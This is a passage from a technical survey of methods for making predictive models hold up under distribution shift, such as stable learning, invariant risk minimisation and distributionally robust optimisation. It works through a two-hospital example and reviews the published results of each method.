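| 20 inputs, $r=1.5$ | 0.523 | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.014 |
| 40 inputs, $r=1.5$ | 0.532 | 0.138 | 0.490 | 0.073 |

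With ten inputs, DWR's error barely changes as the selection bias in the training data gets stronger, while the error of least squares rises steadily. DWR's advantage in average error therefore grows from 0.010 at $r=1.5$ to 0.092 at $r=2.0$.

When trained at $r=1.7$, DWR did worse than least squares in test environments with $r$ above 1.3, where the unstable feature was still a useful proxy for the omitted product. It did much better than least squares below $-1.3$, where the correlation had reversed, so its lower average error depends on how many of the test environments reverse the correlation. Someone who expected only mild changes in the strength of the correlation would have done better with least squares.

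The noise in the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.3, so a model that included the product could have reached an error of about 0.3 in every environment. DWR's error stayed near 0.47 because weighting stops the unstable feature from acting as a proxy for the product but does not add the product to the model. When an analyst can find the missing term, adding it is better than reweighting.

DWR became less effective as the number of inputs grew. It reduced the summed error in the coefficients on the unstable features from 0.243 to 0.052 with ten inputs, but only from 0.661 to 0.606 with forty. With forty inputs, it had to decorrelate 780 pairs instead of 45, using the same number of cases. It still halved the stability error, but the resulting 0.073 was much higher than the 0.010 it achieved with ten inputs.

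*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) later found smaller gains, using 1,000 training cases and a small neural network as the omitted term. With ten inputs, DWR lowered the average squared error from ERM's 0.577 to 0.517. With twenty inputs it was worse than ERM (0.591 against 0.546), and with thirty it was slightly better (0.557 against 0.588). The paper also tested SRDO, which aims to make the inputs fully independent. SRDO shuffles each input separately to create artificial data in which the inputs are unrelated, trains a classifier to tell the real cases from the shuffled ones, and converts the classifier's probabilities into weights. Its average error was close to ERM's in all three settings (0.594, 0.547 and 0.588).

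### Air quality in ten states

Kuang and colleagues also tested DWR on real data, predicting the concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. They trained it on one American state and tested it on ten, including the training state. They measured how much each state's weather differed from the training state's by summing the differences in the average weather variables. DWR predicted worse than the lasso and ridge regression in states with similar weather but better in those whose weather differed most, and it had the lowest stability error. Kuang and colleagues attribute the worse predictions in similar states to the extra variance that weighting introduces.

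The test is less strict than it looks because the researchers chose the penalties using data from four of the ten states, then included those four states in the results. All the methods therefore had some help from other environments, and someone with data from a single state could not have tuned DWR this way. The 2018 method avoided this problem by resampling its training data to create validation sets in which the apparently unstable features had different distributions.

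The data also probably do not meet DWR's assumptions, since the theory requires the analyst to observe every stable feature. Traffic, industry and dry soil all affect PM10, but the inputs describe only the weather. The same weather probably occurs with different PM10 concentrations in different states. Decorrelating the weather variables cannot correct this conditional shift.

### The cost of uneven weights

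Uneven weights make estimates less precise, because a few cases count for a great deal and the rest for little. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_iW_i\big)^2}{\sum_iW_i^2}.$$

In the example of the smokers and the lighters, it is 64% of the actual sample. For two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$, the ideal weights keep a share of

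$$\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}$$

of a large sample. This is 88% for $\rho=0.3$, 71% for $\rho=0.4$ and 55% for $\rho=0.45$. At $\rho=0.5$ it reaches zero. From there on, the weights have infinite variance and a handful of cases dominate the fit however many there are. Removing only the covariance is far cheaper and can keep about four-fifths of the sample at $\rho=0.5$, which explains much of DWR's appeal over methods that aim for full independence.

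When inputs form separate groups, the fractions of the effective sample size kept for each group multiply. If twenty inputs form ten separate pairs, each with a correlation of 0.4, the ideal weights keep $0.714^{10}$, or about 3.5%, so 2,000 cases become equivalent to 69.

DWR makes this problem worse than necessary by removing correlations among the stable features, which do no harm. It removes them because it does not identify which features are stable. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) therefore alternates between weighting and variable selection. After each round of weighting, a sparse model estimates the probability $\mu_j$ that input $j$ is stable. The next round multiplies the covariance of inputs $j$ and $k$ by $1-\mu_j\mu_k$ before squaring it. If both probabilities are 0.9, this cuts the penalty on their correlation to about 4% of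 its full size, so the weights no longer have to remove a correlation that is probably harmless. At the end, a new model uses only the selected inputs.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the lasso can find the stable inputs even when they are still weakly correlated with the unstable ones, so the weights need not be perfect. However, they assume that the omitted term $g(S)$ is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model. This excludes the most troublesome case, in which an unstable input acts as a proxy for $g(S)$.

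### Which features survive the weighting

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, worked out what these methods select under ideal conditions. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of inputs $S$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$$

in the training data. Once these inputs are known, the others do not change the expected outcome. With unlimited data and weights that make all inputs independent with mean zero, weighted least squares gives every input outside this set a coefficient of zero, even if the true relation is nonlinear. The argument is short. Since the inputs are independent, the coefficient on an input $V$ is its weighted covariance with $Y$ divided by its weighted variance. The weights depend only on the inputs, so we can replace $Y$ by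 its expected value $h(S)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_W[V\,h(S)]=\mathbb{E}_W[V]\;\mathbb{E}_W[h(S)]=0.$$

The guarantee for the stable inputs is weaker. For each of them, some weights give a nonzero coefficient, but others may not. If the outcome depends on $S^2$ and $S$ is symmetric around zero, the linear coefficient on $S$ is zero and the method drops an essential input. Xu and colleagues consider such failures very rare, but U-shaped relations are fairly common in medicine, where both low and high values of a measurement can be dangerous.

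With finite data, their bound on the squared error of the coefficients has two parts. One is proportional to the largest weight divided by $n$. The other is proportional to the mean squared error of the estimated weights and shrinks only if the weights improve. The bound is looser for DWR than for SRDO, because weights that remove only covariances can be far from those that produce independence. In simulations with 10,000 cases, the researchers used the weighted coefficients to choose five of ten inputs and then trained a neural network on them. DWR and SRDO identified the stable inputs better than the lasso, random forests and other standard methods, and the resulting networks had lower and more even errors. But when the outcome was a complicated nonlinear function and selection was strong, DWR failed to find the stable inputs and SRDO did much better. All methods had the advantage of being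 given the exact number of stable inputs, five.

The definition of the minimal stable variable set also reveals the main limit of the whole family. It refers only to the training data, so it includes any input that adds information there, whether or not that information is reliable elsewhere. Take a single hospital from the earlier example, with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, $X_2=Y+u$, normal noises and a variance of 0.25 for $u$. The expected outcome is

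$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=0.2X_1+0.8X_2,$$

so both inputs belong to the set, although $X_2$ is an effect of the outcome and its relation to $Y$ may reverse at the next hospital. Weights that depend only on the inputs do not alter this expected value, and the linear model expresses it exactly. Weighted least squares therefore converges to 0.2 and 0.8, as ordinary least squares does. Weighting only makes the estimates noisier. Since the correlation between the two inputs is 0.67, the ideal weights would even have infinite variance.

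The methods thus protect against covariate shift combined with a misspecified model. They assume that the unstable features carry no information about the outcome once the stable ones are known. Kuang and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in one of their 2018 simulations by letting the outcome affect which cases entered the sample, and balancing still helped. They explain that the stable features largely determined the outcome there, so controlling for them weakened the remaining association. That explanation does not apply to an input like $X_2$, which retains a great deal of information about $Y$ after accounting for $X_1$. In the census and traffic data of the WhyShift testbed, most large accuracy losses came from conditional shift, which these methods do not address.

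### Random weights as artificial environments

He and colleagues draw many sets of weights at random instead of searching for the right ones. Each set is a random function of the inputs, and the weighted data serve as an additional environment. A penalty borrowed from methods that compare environments discourages the model from using inputs whose best coefficients vary between these artificial environments. The algorithm draws new weights at every training step, so it does not depend on a few draws.

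This works if random weighting changes the coefficients on unstable features more than those on stable ones. The paper proves this for one stable input $S$ and one unstable input $V$, but the proof assumes that the covariance with the omitted term varies more across the weightings for $V$ than for $S$. The theorem also requires the weights to leave the inputs' variances and correlation unchanged. Under that condition, the assumption is algebraically equivalent to the conclusion, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

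In the setting where DWR lowered the average squared error from 0.577 to 0.517, random weighting lowered it to 0.418 and reduced the worst error from 1.15 to 0.62. With twenty inputs, where DWR made predictions worse, random weighting lowered the average error from 0.546 to 0.498. The researchers also predicted house prices in King County, Washington, after training on houses built between 1900 and 1919, and incomes in nine demographic groups after training on white women. Random weighting had its clearest advantage in the worst environments, while some competing methods predicted house prices less accurately than ERM.

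Random weights have the same main limitation as decorrelating weights. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8 under every weighting that depends only on the inputs, so a penalty on their variation would not penalise the use of $X_2$.

### Weighting in deep networks

An image has no ready-made list of stable and unstable inputs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, instead decorrelate the features that a neural network computes from the image. In their method, StableNet, each pair of features $z_j$ and $z_k$ passes through several random functions of the form

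$$h(z)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega z+\phi),$$

where $\omega$ comes from a normal distribution and $\phi$ is a random angle. Two features may be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, but this dependence tends to appear as a correlation between such functions. StableNet chooses weights that make the squared covariances between them as small as possible, updates the network with those weights, and repeats. Networks train on small batches of images, which contain too few cases to estimate dependence well, so StableNet also keeps a running summary of features and weights from earlier batches.

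Besides PACS, the benchmarks were VLCS (photographs from four sources), NICO (objects in varied surroundings) and MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds). The tests used ResNet-18 for the photographs and drawings, and a smaller network for the digits.

| Training data | Plain network | StableNet |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, training styles of similar size | 79.9% | 84.7% |
| PACS, one style five times as common | 72.9% | 79.7% |
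| VLCS, training sources of similar size | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| VLCS, one source five times as common | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| NICO, dominant surroundings differ by class | 51.7% | 59.8% |
| MNIST-M, random backgrounds | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| MNIST-M, 95% of each digit on one background | 66.1% | 75.5% |

The MNIST-M results fit the proposed mechanism best, because StableNet's gain rises from 0.4 to 9.4 percentage points as the background becomes a stronger false clue. On NICO, a version of StableNet that removed only linear correlations was less accurate than the full version. On PACS, with similar amounts of training data from each style, StableNet did slightly worse than RSC, a method that hides the features the network relies on most during training and that reached 85.2% accuracy.

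A network's features are not guaranteed to separate stable information from unstable information. If one feature responds to both a dog and the water around it, reweighting the images cannot separate the two. Sample weights may also lose their influence once a large network fits every training example, as they do in overparameterised linear models. StableNet changes its sample weights while the features are still forming, so the linear result does not directly apply, but it is a reason to check whether StableNet's gains persist with longer training.

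The evidence for stable learning comes from a small group of connected researchers. Peng Cui of Tsinghua University co-authored all six papers, including He and colleagues' comparison, in which DWR performed worse than in its original tests.

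## Can a model learn only what holds in every environment?

Decorrelating weights cannot remove $X_2$, which the outcome causes, but comparing hospitals can identify it. In the two-input example, the coefficient on $X_2$ differs between the two training hospitals, while a regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Several methods use this comparison to choose a model.

### Invariant causal prediction

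Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed testing every subset of the inputs. For a subset $S$, the hypothesis is that some coefficients $\gamma$, equal to zero outside $S$, satisfy

$$Y^e=X^e\gamma+\varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$, where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the inputs in $S$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The method keeps the subsets that the test does not reject and returns the inputs that all of them share.

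If $S^*$ consists of all the direct causes of $Y$, and the environments differ only through changes to other variables, then the distribution of $Y$ given $S^*$ stays the same. Suppose the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ at most 5% of the time. Whenever it accepts $S^*$, the inputs common to all accepted subsets belong to $S^*$, so the method returns a false cause at most 5% of the time. This bound depends only on the test of $S^*$, so it holds however many other subsets are tested.

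With unlimited data, the two-input example gives these results:

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients, hospital 1 | Coefficients, hospital 2 | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Yes |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.83 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.29 and 0.71 | No |

The test accepts the empty subset because $Y$ has the same distribution in both hospitals. The accepted subsets therefore have no variable in common, and the method returns no causes. If $X_1$ had a variance of 3 in the second hospital, the variance of $Y$ would be 4 there instead of 2. The test would then reject the empty subset, and the method would return $X_1$. An analyst who only wants predictions could use the accepted subset with the lowest error, which is $X_1$ in either case. But the 5% guarantee does not cover that choice, and with few patients the test may fail to reject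 subsets that contain $X_2$.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with experiments that disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, which rules out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W remains a plausible cause.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs, since twenty inputs have over a million subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues add that it makes little sense to look for causes among the pixels of an image. They also object to the requirement that the noise have the same distribution in every environment. If severity were harder to predict in one hospital, the test would reject even $X_1$.

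### Invariant Risk Minimisation

Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in response, learns a representation $\Phi(X)$ instead of selecting inputs. The representation is invariant if a single classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every environment. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means that the expected outcome given $\Phi(X)$ is the same everywhere. The noise may vary. The full problem has two levels:

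$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a penalty to replace it. Measuring how far $w$ lies from the best classifier in each environment does not work. If $\Phi$ contains $X_2$ multiplied by a small number, the best classifier compensates with a huge coefficient, and the distance jumps to zero only when that number is exactly zero. They therefore penalise the gradient of the risk, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. A further difficulty is that one can shrink this penalty by making $\Phi$ smaller and $w$ larger, without changing any prediction. Fixing $w$ at 1 prevents this and gives the practical version, IRMv1:

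$$\min_{f}\;\sum_e\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error in any environment.

For squared error, the derivative is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY])$. With $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ it is zero when

$$w_1^2+2w_1w_2+(2+c)\,w_2^2=w_1+2w_2.$$

This equation must hold for both $c=0.1$ and $c=0.4$. Subtracting one case from the other leaves $0.3\,w_2^2=0$, so $w_2$ must be zero, and $w_1$ is then 0 or 1. The better solution is $w_1=1$, which uses only $X_1$. At the pooled fit, the derivatives are $-0.19$ in the first hospital and $+0.19$ in the second, so they cancel in the merged data, whereas squaring them first gives a positive sum.

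The constraint holds exactly only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Minimising the IRMv1 objective for this example gives the following rules:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Average training error | Error where $X_2=-Y+u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled fit) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.96 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weight on $X_2$ shrinks slowly as $\lambda$ grows because the penalty depends on the weight's fourth power. But at $\lambda=100$, the rule already achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in error after a reversal, while training error has risen by 40% of its eventual increase.

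Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, training at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and testing at 0.9. ERM classified 87.4% of training images correctly, but only 17.1% of test images. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far from the 75% a model would score by recognising the digit's shape perfectly.

### Equal risks and matching gradients

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the errors themselves across environments. Its most common form, V-REx, minimises the average error plus a multiple of the variance of the errors. In the example, the pooled fit has an error of 0.104 in the first hospital and 0.296 in the second. For any linear rule, this difference is $0.3\,w_2^2$, so the errors are equal only if the rule ignores $X_2$. The best such rule is $X_1$ alone.

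Equal risk is a reasonable aim only if the stable rule has the same error everywhere. Suppose the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 1 in the first hospital and 2 in the second, while $c$ is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The rule that uses $X_1$ alone now has errors of 1 and 2, which V-REx penalises. A rule with weights of 0.35 on $X_1$ and 0.65 on $X_2$ has an error of 0.29 in both hospitals. V-REx would prefer this second rule however strong the penalty, because its risks are equal and their average is far lower. IRM still rejects $X_2$, because its constraint depends on which prediction is best, not on how much error remains.

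In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) compare the directions in which training on each environment would move the model. Their objective is the average loss minus a multiple of the average inner product $G_i\cdot G_j$ between pairs of environments, where $G_e$ is the gradient of the risk in environment $e$. When the product is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the risk in one environment also lowers it in the other. Minimising this objective directly requires second derivatives, so they use an approximate algorithm called Fish. Fish copies the model, updates the copy on a small batch from each environment in turn, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy.

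An example from Shi and colleagues has four binary features. The first predicts the label correctly 93% of the time in every environment. Each environment also has its own extra feature, which is correct 97% of the time there and absent elsewhere. ERM learned the extra features of the two training environments and was right in 97% of training cases, but in only 57% of cases from a third environment. Gradient matching and Fish both relied mainly on the first feature and were right in 93% of cases in the training environments and in the third. IRM's constraint would not have helped, because the ERM rule is already the best rule in each training environment and so counts as invariant. Shi and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method that penalises the variance of the gradients.

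In the two-input example, these strengths are reversed. At the pooled fit, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $-0.24$ in one hospital and $+0.24$ in the other. In general, the two gradients differ by $0.6\,w_2$, so penalising their variance pushes $X_2$ out of the model. Matching their directions reduces its weight only slightly. If $w_1=1-w_2$ and $w_2$ is below 0.71, giving $X_2$ more weight would reduce the error in both hospitals, and their gradients point the same way. The rule with the lowest average error among those with perfectly aligned gradients therefore gives $X_2$ a weight of almost 0.71, compared with 0.80 in the pooled fit. Matching gradient directions discourages features that help in one environment and do nothing or harm in another, but it has little effect on a feature that helps everywhere by varying amounts.

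### Invariant least squares

The environment-invariant least squares method of Fan and colleagues returns to selecting individual inputs. For environments with weights $\omega_e$ that sum to 1, it minimises

$$\sum_e\omega_eR^e(\beta)+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq0}\;\sum_e\omega_e\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X_j^e\,(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The second part penalises each input the model uses if that input is correlated with the prediction error in at least one environment. Ordinary least squares makes this correlation zero in the pooled data, where a positive correlation in one hospital can cancel a negative one in another.

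For the pooled fit, the covariances of $X_2$ with the error are 0.12 and $-0.12$. The rule that uses $X_1$ alone has zero penalty, because its error is uncorrelated with $X_1$ and the penalty covers only inputs in the model. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 57, this rule has the lowest total, and the coefficient on $X_2$ is exactly zero, whereas in IRMv1 it is only small. However, the penalty jumps whenever an input enters or leaves the model, so finding the exact minimum can again require comparing all subsets of inputs.

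The more alike the environments are, the larger $\gamma$ has to be. With noise variances of 0.24 and 0.26 instead of 0.1 and 0.4, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 12,500. In a real sample, chance differences between the hospitals could easily hide the instability.

*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) extends the method to datasets in which many outcomes are missing. A model first predicts the missing outcomes. Treating these predictions as real data would carry the model's errors into the penalty, so Jia and Bradic estimate the errors from the cases with known outcomes and subtract them. For a simple average, suppose the predicted outcomes average 13 over all patients, and the patients with known outcomes have a predicted average of 12 and a true average of 10. The predictions for those patients are 2 too high on average, so the corrected estimate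 is $13-2=11$. Applying the same correction to the errors and covariances in the objective keeps the objective accurate in large samples, even when the prediction model is poor. The correction requires outcomes to be missing completely at random, an assumption that fails if a hospital follows up only its sickest patients.

In the simulations, which had two environments and 30% to 70% of outcomes missing, filling in the missing outcomes without correction worked very well when the prediction model was accurate. When the model was biased, this led to the selection of the wrong inputs, and the corrected method did better than both uncorrected filling in and discarding the incomplete cases. The corrected method's advantage was largest with nonlinear relations and a tree-based prediction model.

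Jia and Bradic also tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, hiding 85% of the outcomes for 2012 and predicting them with a model trained on 2011 data. Each month served once as the test environment. The corrected method had the lowest errors on the days that were easiest to predict, and on the hardest days it did about as well as discarding the incomplete cases. But they chose $\gamma$ separately for each day of the month to minimise the test error, which nobody could do in practice. They compared only versions of the invariant method, so the experiment does not show whether any of them would have predicted better than a pooled fit.

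### Too few environments

According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), IRM's main guarantee covers linear representations and linear classifiers. A rule that is invariant across the training environments is invariant in all environments, provided the data meet certain conditions and the training environments meet some demanding ones.

Adding one more unstable input to the example shows why. Let $X_3=Y+u_3$ be another effect of the outcome, such as the number of visits by a specialist. The noise in $X_2$ again has variances of 0.1 and 0.4 in the two hospitals, while the noise in $X_3$ has variances of 0.4 and 0.1. The average of the two inputs is

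$$\frac{X_2+X_3}{2}=Y+\frac{u_2+u_3}{2},$$

and its noise has a variance of $0.5/4=0.125$ in both hospitals. The average therefore looks perfectly stable, even though neither input is. The best rule that uses it together with $X_1$ has an error of 0.11 in both hospitals, so IRM and V-REx prefer it to $X_1$ alone. In a hospital where both relations change sign, its error is 6.8.

A third training hospital in which both variances were 0.1 would reveal the problem, because the noise in the average would have a variance of 0.05. In general, each environment adds one equation to IRMv1's constraint, and with several unstable features there are several ways to satisfy it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that, for a linear model of this general kind, IRM needs more training environments than there are independent unstable features. An image may contain hundreds of such features,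 while the usual datasets have only a handful of environments.

Invariant least squares avoids this problem with only two hospitals. It checks $X_2$ and $X_3$ separately, and each remains correlated with the error. The check requires each input to be meaningful on its own, so it suits clinical measurements better than pixels.

With nonlinear representations, even many environments may not be enough, because IRM's constraint only restricts predictions where there are training data. For example, a rule could predict $X_1$ whenever $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ by less than 6, and otherwise predict $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$, as the pooled fit does. Fewer than one patient in a million in the training hospitals has a larger difference, so the rule is practically identical to the stable one there and incurs almost no penalty. If a new hospital routinely orders ten additional tests for everyone, almost all its patients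 fall under the second part of the rule, and their predictions are too high by 8. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that a representation can come extremely close to satisfying IRM's constraint and still behave like ERM on data sufficiently far from the training data. IRM won't necessarily choose such a rule, but its objective does not discourage it.

### An unstable rule with no penalty

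IRMv1 can also fail where the full definition of IRM succeeds. Kamath and colleagues showed this in 2021 with very small problems in which the label and two features each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. In the following example, the stable feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature has the opposite sign to the label in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other.

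A rule can have zero IRMv1 penalty without being invariant. One such rule predicts 0.956 when both features are $+1$, $-0.956$ when both are $-1$, and 0.294 times the stable feature when they disagree. Its penalty is zero because multiplying its predictions by a common factor would not reduce the squared error in either environment. But when it predicts 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so it is not invariant. The rule is slightly overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the derivative that IRMv1 uses. It fails the full definition, which allows any classifier on top of the representation, not only a change of scale.

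| Rule | Average training error | Error when the unstable feature is wrong in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.311 | 0.607 |
| Best symmetric rule with no IRMv1 penalty | 0.318 | 0.765 |
| Stable feature only | 0.360 | 0.360 |

A symmetric rule is one that reverses its prediction when both features change sign. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the unwanted rule incurs no penalty. Under a large shift, that rule does even worse than the pooled fit. If the stable feature matched the label in less than about 85% of cases, this solution would not exist, so the failure depends on details that an analyst would not normally think to check.

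The results of Rosenfeld et al. and Kamath et al. assume unlimited data in every training environment, so data from more patients at the same hospitals would not solve these problems.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, tried to explain why methods with strong theoretical foundations have not consistently beaten ERM. They list conditions under which a classifier that is optimal in the training environments is optimal everywhere. Adding any one of three further conditions is sufficient: the representation responds only to the causes of the label; the training environments cover every combination of causes and unstable features, such as cows and camels on every background; or the classifier remains optimal after every alteration of the images that leaves the causes unchanged.

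Nobody can verify these conditions with a few training environments, so methods can only encourage them, and Vuong and colleagues argue that this may undermine a necessary condition. One necessary condition is that the classifier is optimal in every training environment, which a strong penalty can prevent. The other is that the representation keeps all the information in the input about the causes. Suppose the hump and the long neck each identify a camel in every training photograph. A network that uses only the hump is optimal on these photographs but fails on a later one in which a rider hides the hump. Penalties for invariance do not make the network learn to use the neck as well. Vuong and colleagues suggest that combining several networks helps because different networks tend to learn different features.

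This explanation applies to a narrower set of problems than the title suggests. In the paper's causal model, the unstable features carry no information about the label once the causes are known, and the label probabilities for a given image are the same in every environment. $X_2$ does not fit this model because it is an effect of the outcome. In the two-input example, no rule is optimal in both training hospitals, so the paper's first necessary condition cannot be met, yet $X_1$ alone still gives a good stable rule. The shifts the paper analyses are essentially covariate shifts, for which a flexible ERM model with enough varied data is already hard to beat.

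### Environments inferred from merged data

All the methods so far require each case to be labelled with its environment, but many datasets combine several sources without such labels. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* proposes learning the environments and the invariant relation together. Its algorithm alternates between dividing the data into groups across which relations differ and fitting a predictor that is stable across the current groups. Environment inference for invariant learning starts from a model that already relies on unstable features and searches for the division of the data that maximises IRM's penalty for that model.

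However, merged data alone cannot show which feature is stable. Suppose two equally large hospitals record two warning signs, which are independent of each other among patients with the same outcome. In one case, the first sign is right 80% of the time in both hospitals, while the second is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In another case, the signs swap roles. In the merged records, each sign is right 80% of the time and both are right together 64% of the time, whichever case holds. The two merged datasets have the same distribution, so every algorithm must treat them alike, even though the sign it should rely on at a new hospital differs between the two cases. Arjovsky describes generalisation to new distributions as unsolvable without assumptions, and inferring the environments requires further assumptions.

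Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, criticise the earlier methods on similar grounds, because it is unclear what the inferred environments represent or how much invariance they ensure. Their alternative, stable risk minimisation, considers all sub-populations that make up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the training data. The algorithm first searches for the sub-population in which the distribution of $Y$ given the representation differs most from that in the whole dataset. It then changes the representation to reduce this difference, and repeats both steps.

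Their main assumption, which they state explicitly, is that the variation among training sub-populations limits how much the relation between representation and outcome can change in the target. In particular, a relation that is the same in all these sub-populations must also be the same in the target. The training data cannot confirm this.

Taken literally, the measure's definition also rates all representations as equally unstable when the outcome is continuous. Liu and colleagues define the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and let the search use the outcomes. With $\alpha_0=0.2$, the search can select the patients whose outcomes are in the highest fifth among patients with the same features. The divergence is then $\ln5\approx1.61$, the largest possible value, whether the features are $X_1$, $X_2$ or both. For regression, the algorithm approximates the distributions by normal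 curves around fitted predictions, so any preference for $X_1$ has to come from that approximation.

Extra information about the cases can provide what the merged data lack. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that uses such information to divide the data while learning the invariant representation. ZIN assumes that every training environment is a mixture of a few basic, linearly independent ones. In the example of the two warning signs, the date of admission would help if one hospital had contributed the older records and the other the newer ones, but not if both had contributed equally in every year.

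## What does training for the worst case protect against?

Invariance methods assume that some relation holds in every environment and try to find it. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of distributions that the model might meet, the ambiguity set $\mathcal Q$, and trains the model for the worst of them:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

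In the standard form, $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution within a chosen radius $r$ of the training data. At $r=0$, DRO is the same as ERM. If the target distribution lies in $\mathcal Q$, the model's loss there cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimised, but DRO gives no bound for targets outside the set.

The protection depends on the measure of distance as well as the radius. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $Q$ can only change how common each kind of training case is, so the worst $Q$ gives more weight to cases with high losses. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, $Q$ can also contain cases unlike any in the training data.

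### What the radius does

For a linear model with squared error, we can work out the effect of a Wasserstein ball exactly. Suppose that $Q$ may move the inputs of each case, but not its outcome, by a root-mean-square distance of at most $r$. Moving a case by a distance $\delta$ changes its prediction by at most $\lVert w\rVert\delta$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The damage is greatest when cases with larger errors move proportionally further, and the worst mean squared error is then

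$$\big(\sqrt{\text{training error}}+r\lVert w\rVert\big)^2.$$

DRO therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, whichever inputs they belong to. Applying it to the pooled data from the two hospitals, with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=Y+u$, gives these rules:

| Radius $r$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Training error | Error where $X_2=-Y+u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled fit) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.96 |
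| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 4.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 2.73 |
| 1.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ball needs a radius of about 2.8 to contain the hospital with the reversed relation, but from 1.6 onwards the model ignores both inputs and predicts the same value for everyone. Researchers call DRO over-cautious or over-pessimistic because of this behaviour. The rule that uses $X_1$ alone has an error of 1 everywhere, but no radius produces it, because the ball allows $X_1$ to move as freely as $X_2$.

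*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a simulation with one stable and one unstable input. As the radius grew, both coefficients shrank. Errors varied less across environments, but the average error was much higher than ERM's. In another simulation, the unstable inputs were effects of the outcome, and their relation to it was weaker in the test environments than in training. In the last test environment, Wasserstein DRO had an error of 1.165, compared with 0.824 for ERM and 0.504 for IRM.

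The paper's own method, stable adversarial learning, changes the shape of the ball. It compares training environments to estimate which inputs are stable, and penalises changes to those inputs more heavily. The worst distribution then differs from the training data mainly in its unstable inputs. In the same test environment, this reduced the error to 0.458. The improvement depends on having several environments to compare, which ordinary DRO does not require.

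Some ambiguity sets are too large to be useful. A classical model of contaminated data allows a small fraction of cases to take any values. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst-case risk can then be infinite. With squared error, for example, if 1% of cases can have unlimited outcomes, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every model, so the objective can't be used to rank models.

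### Worst cases and real shifts

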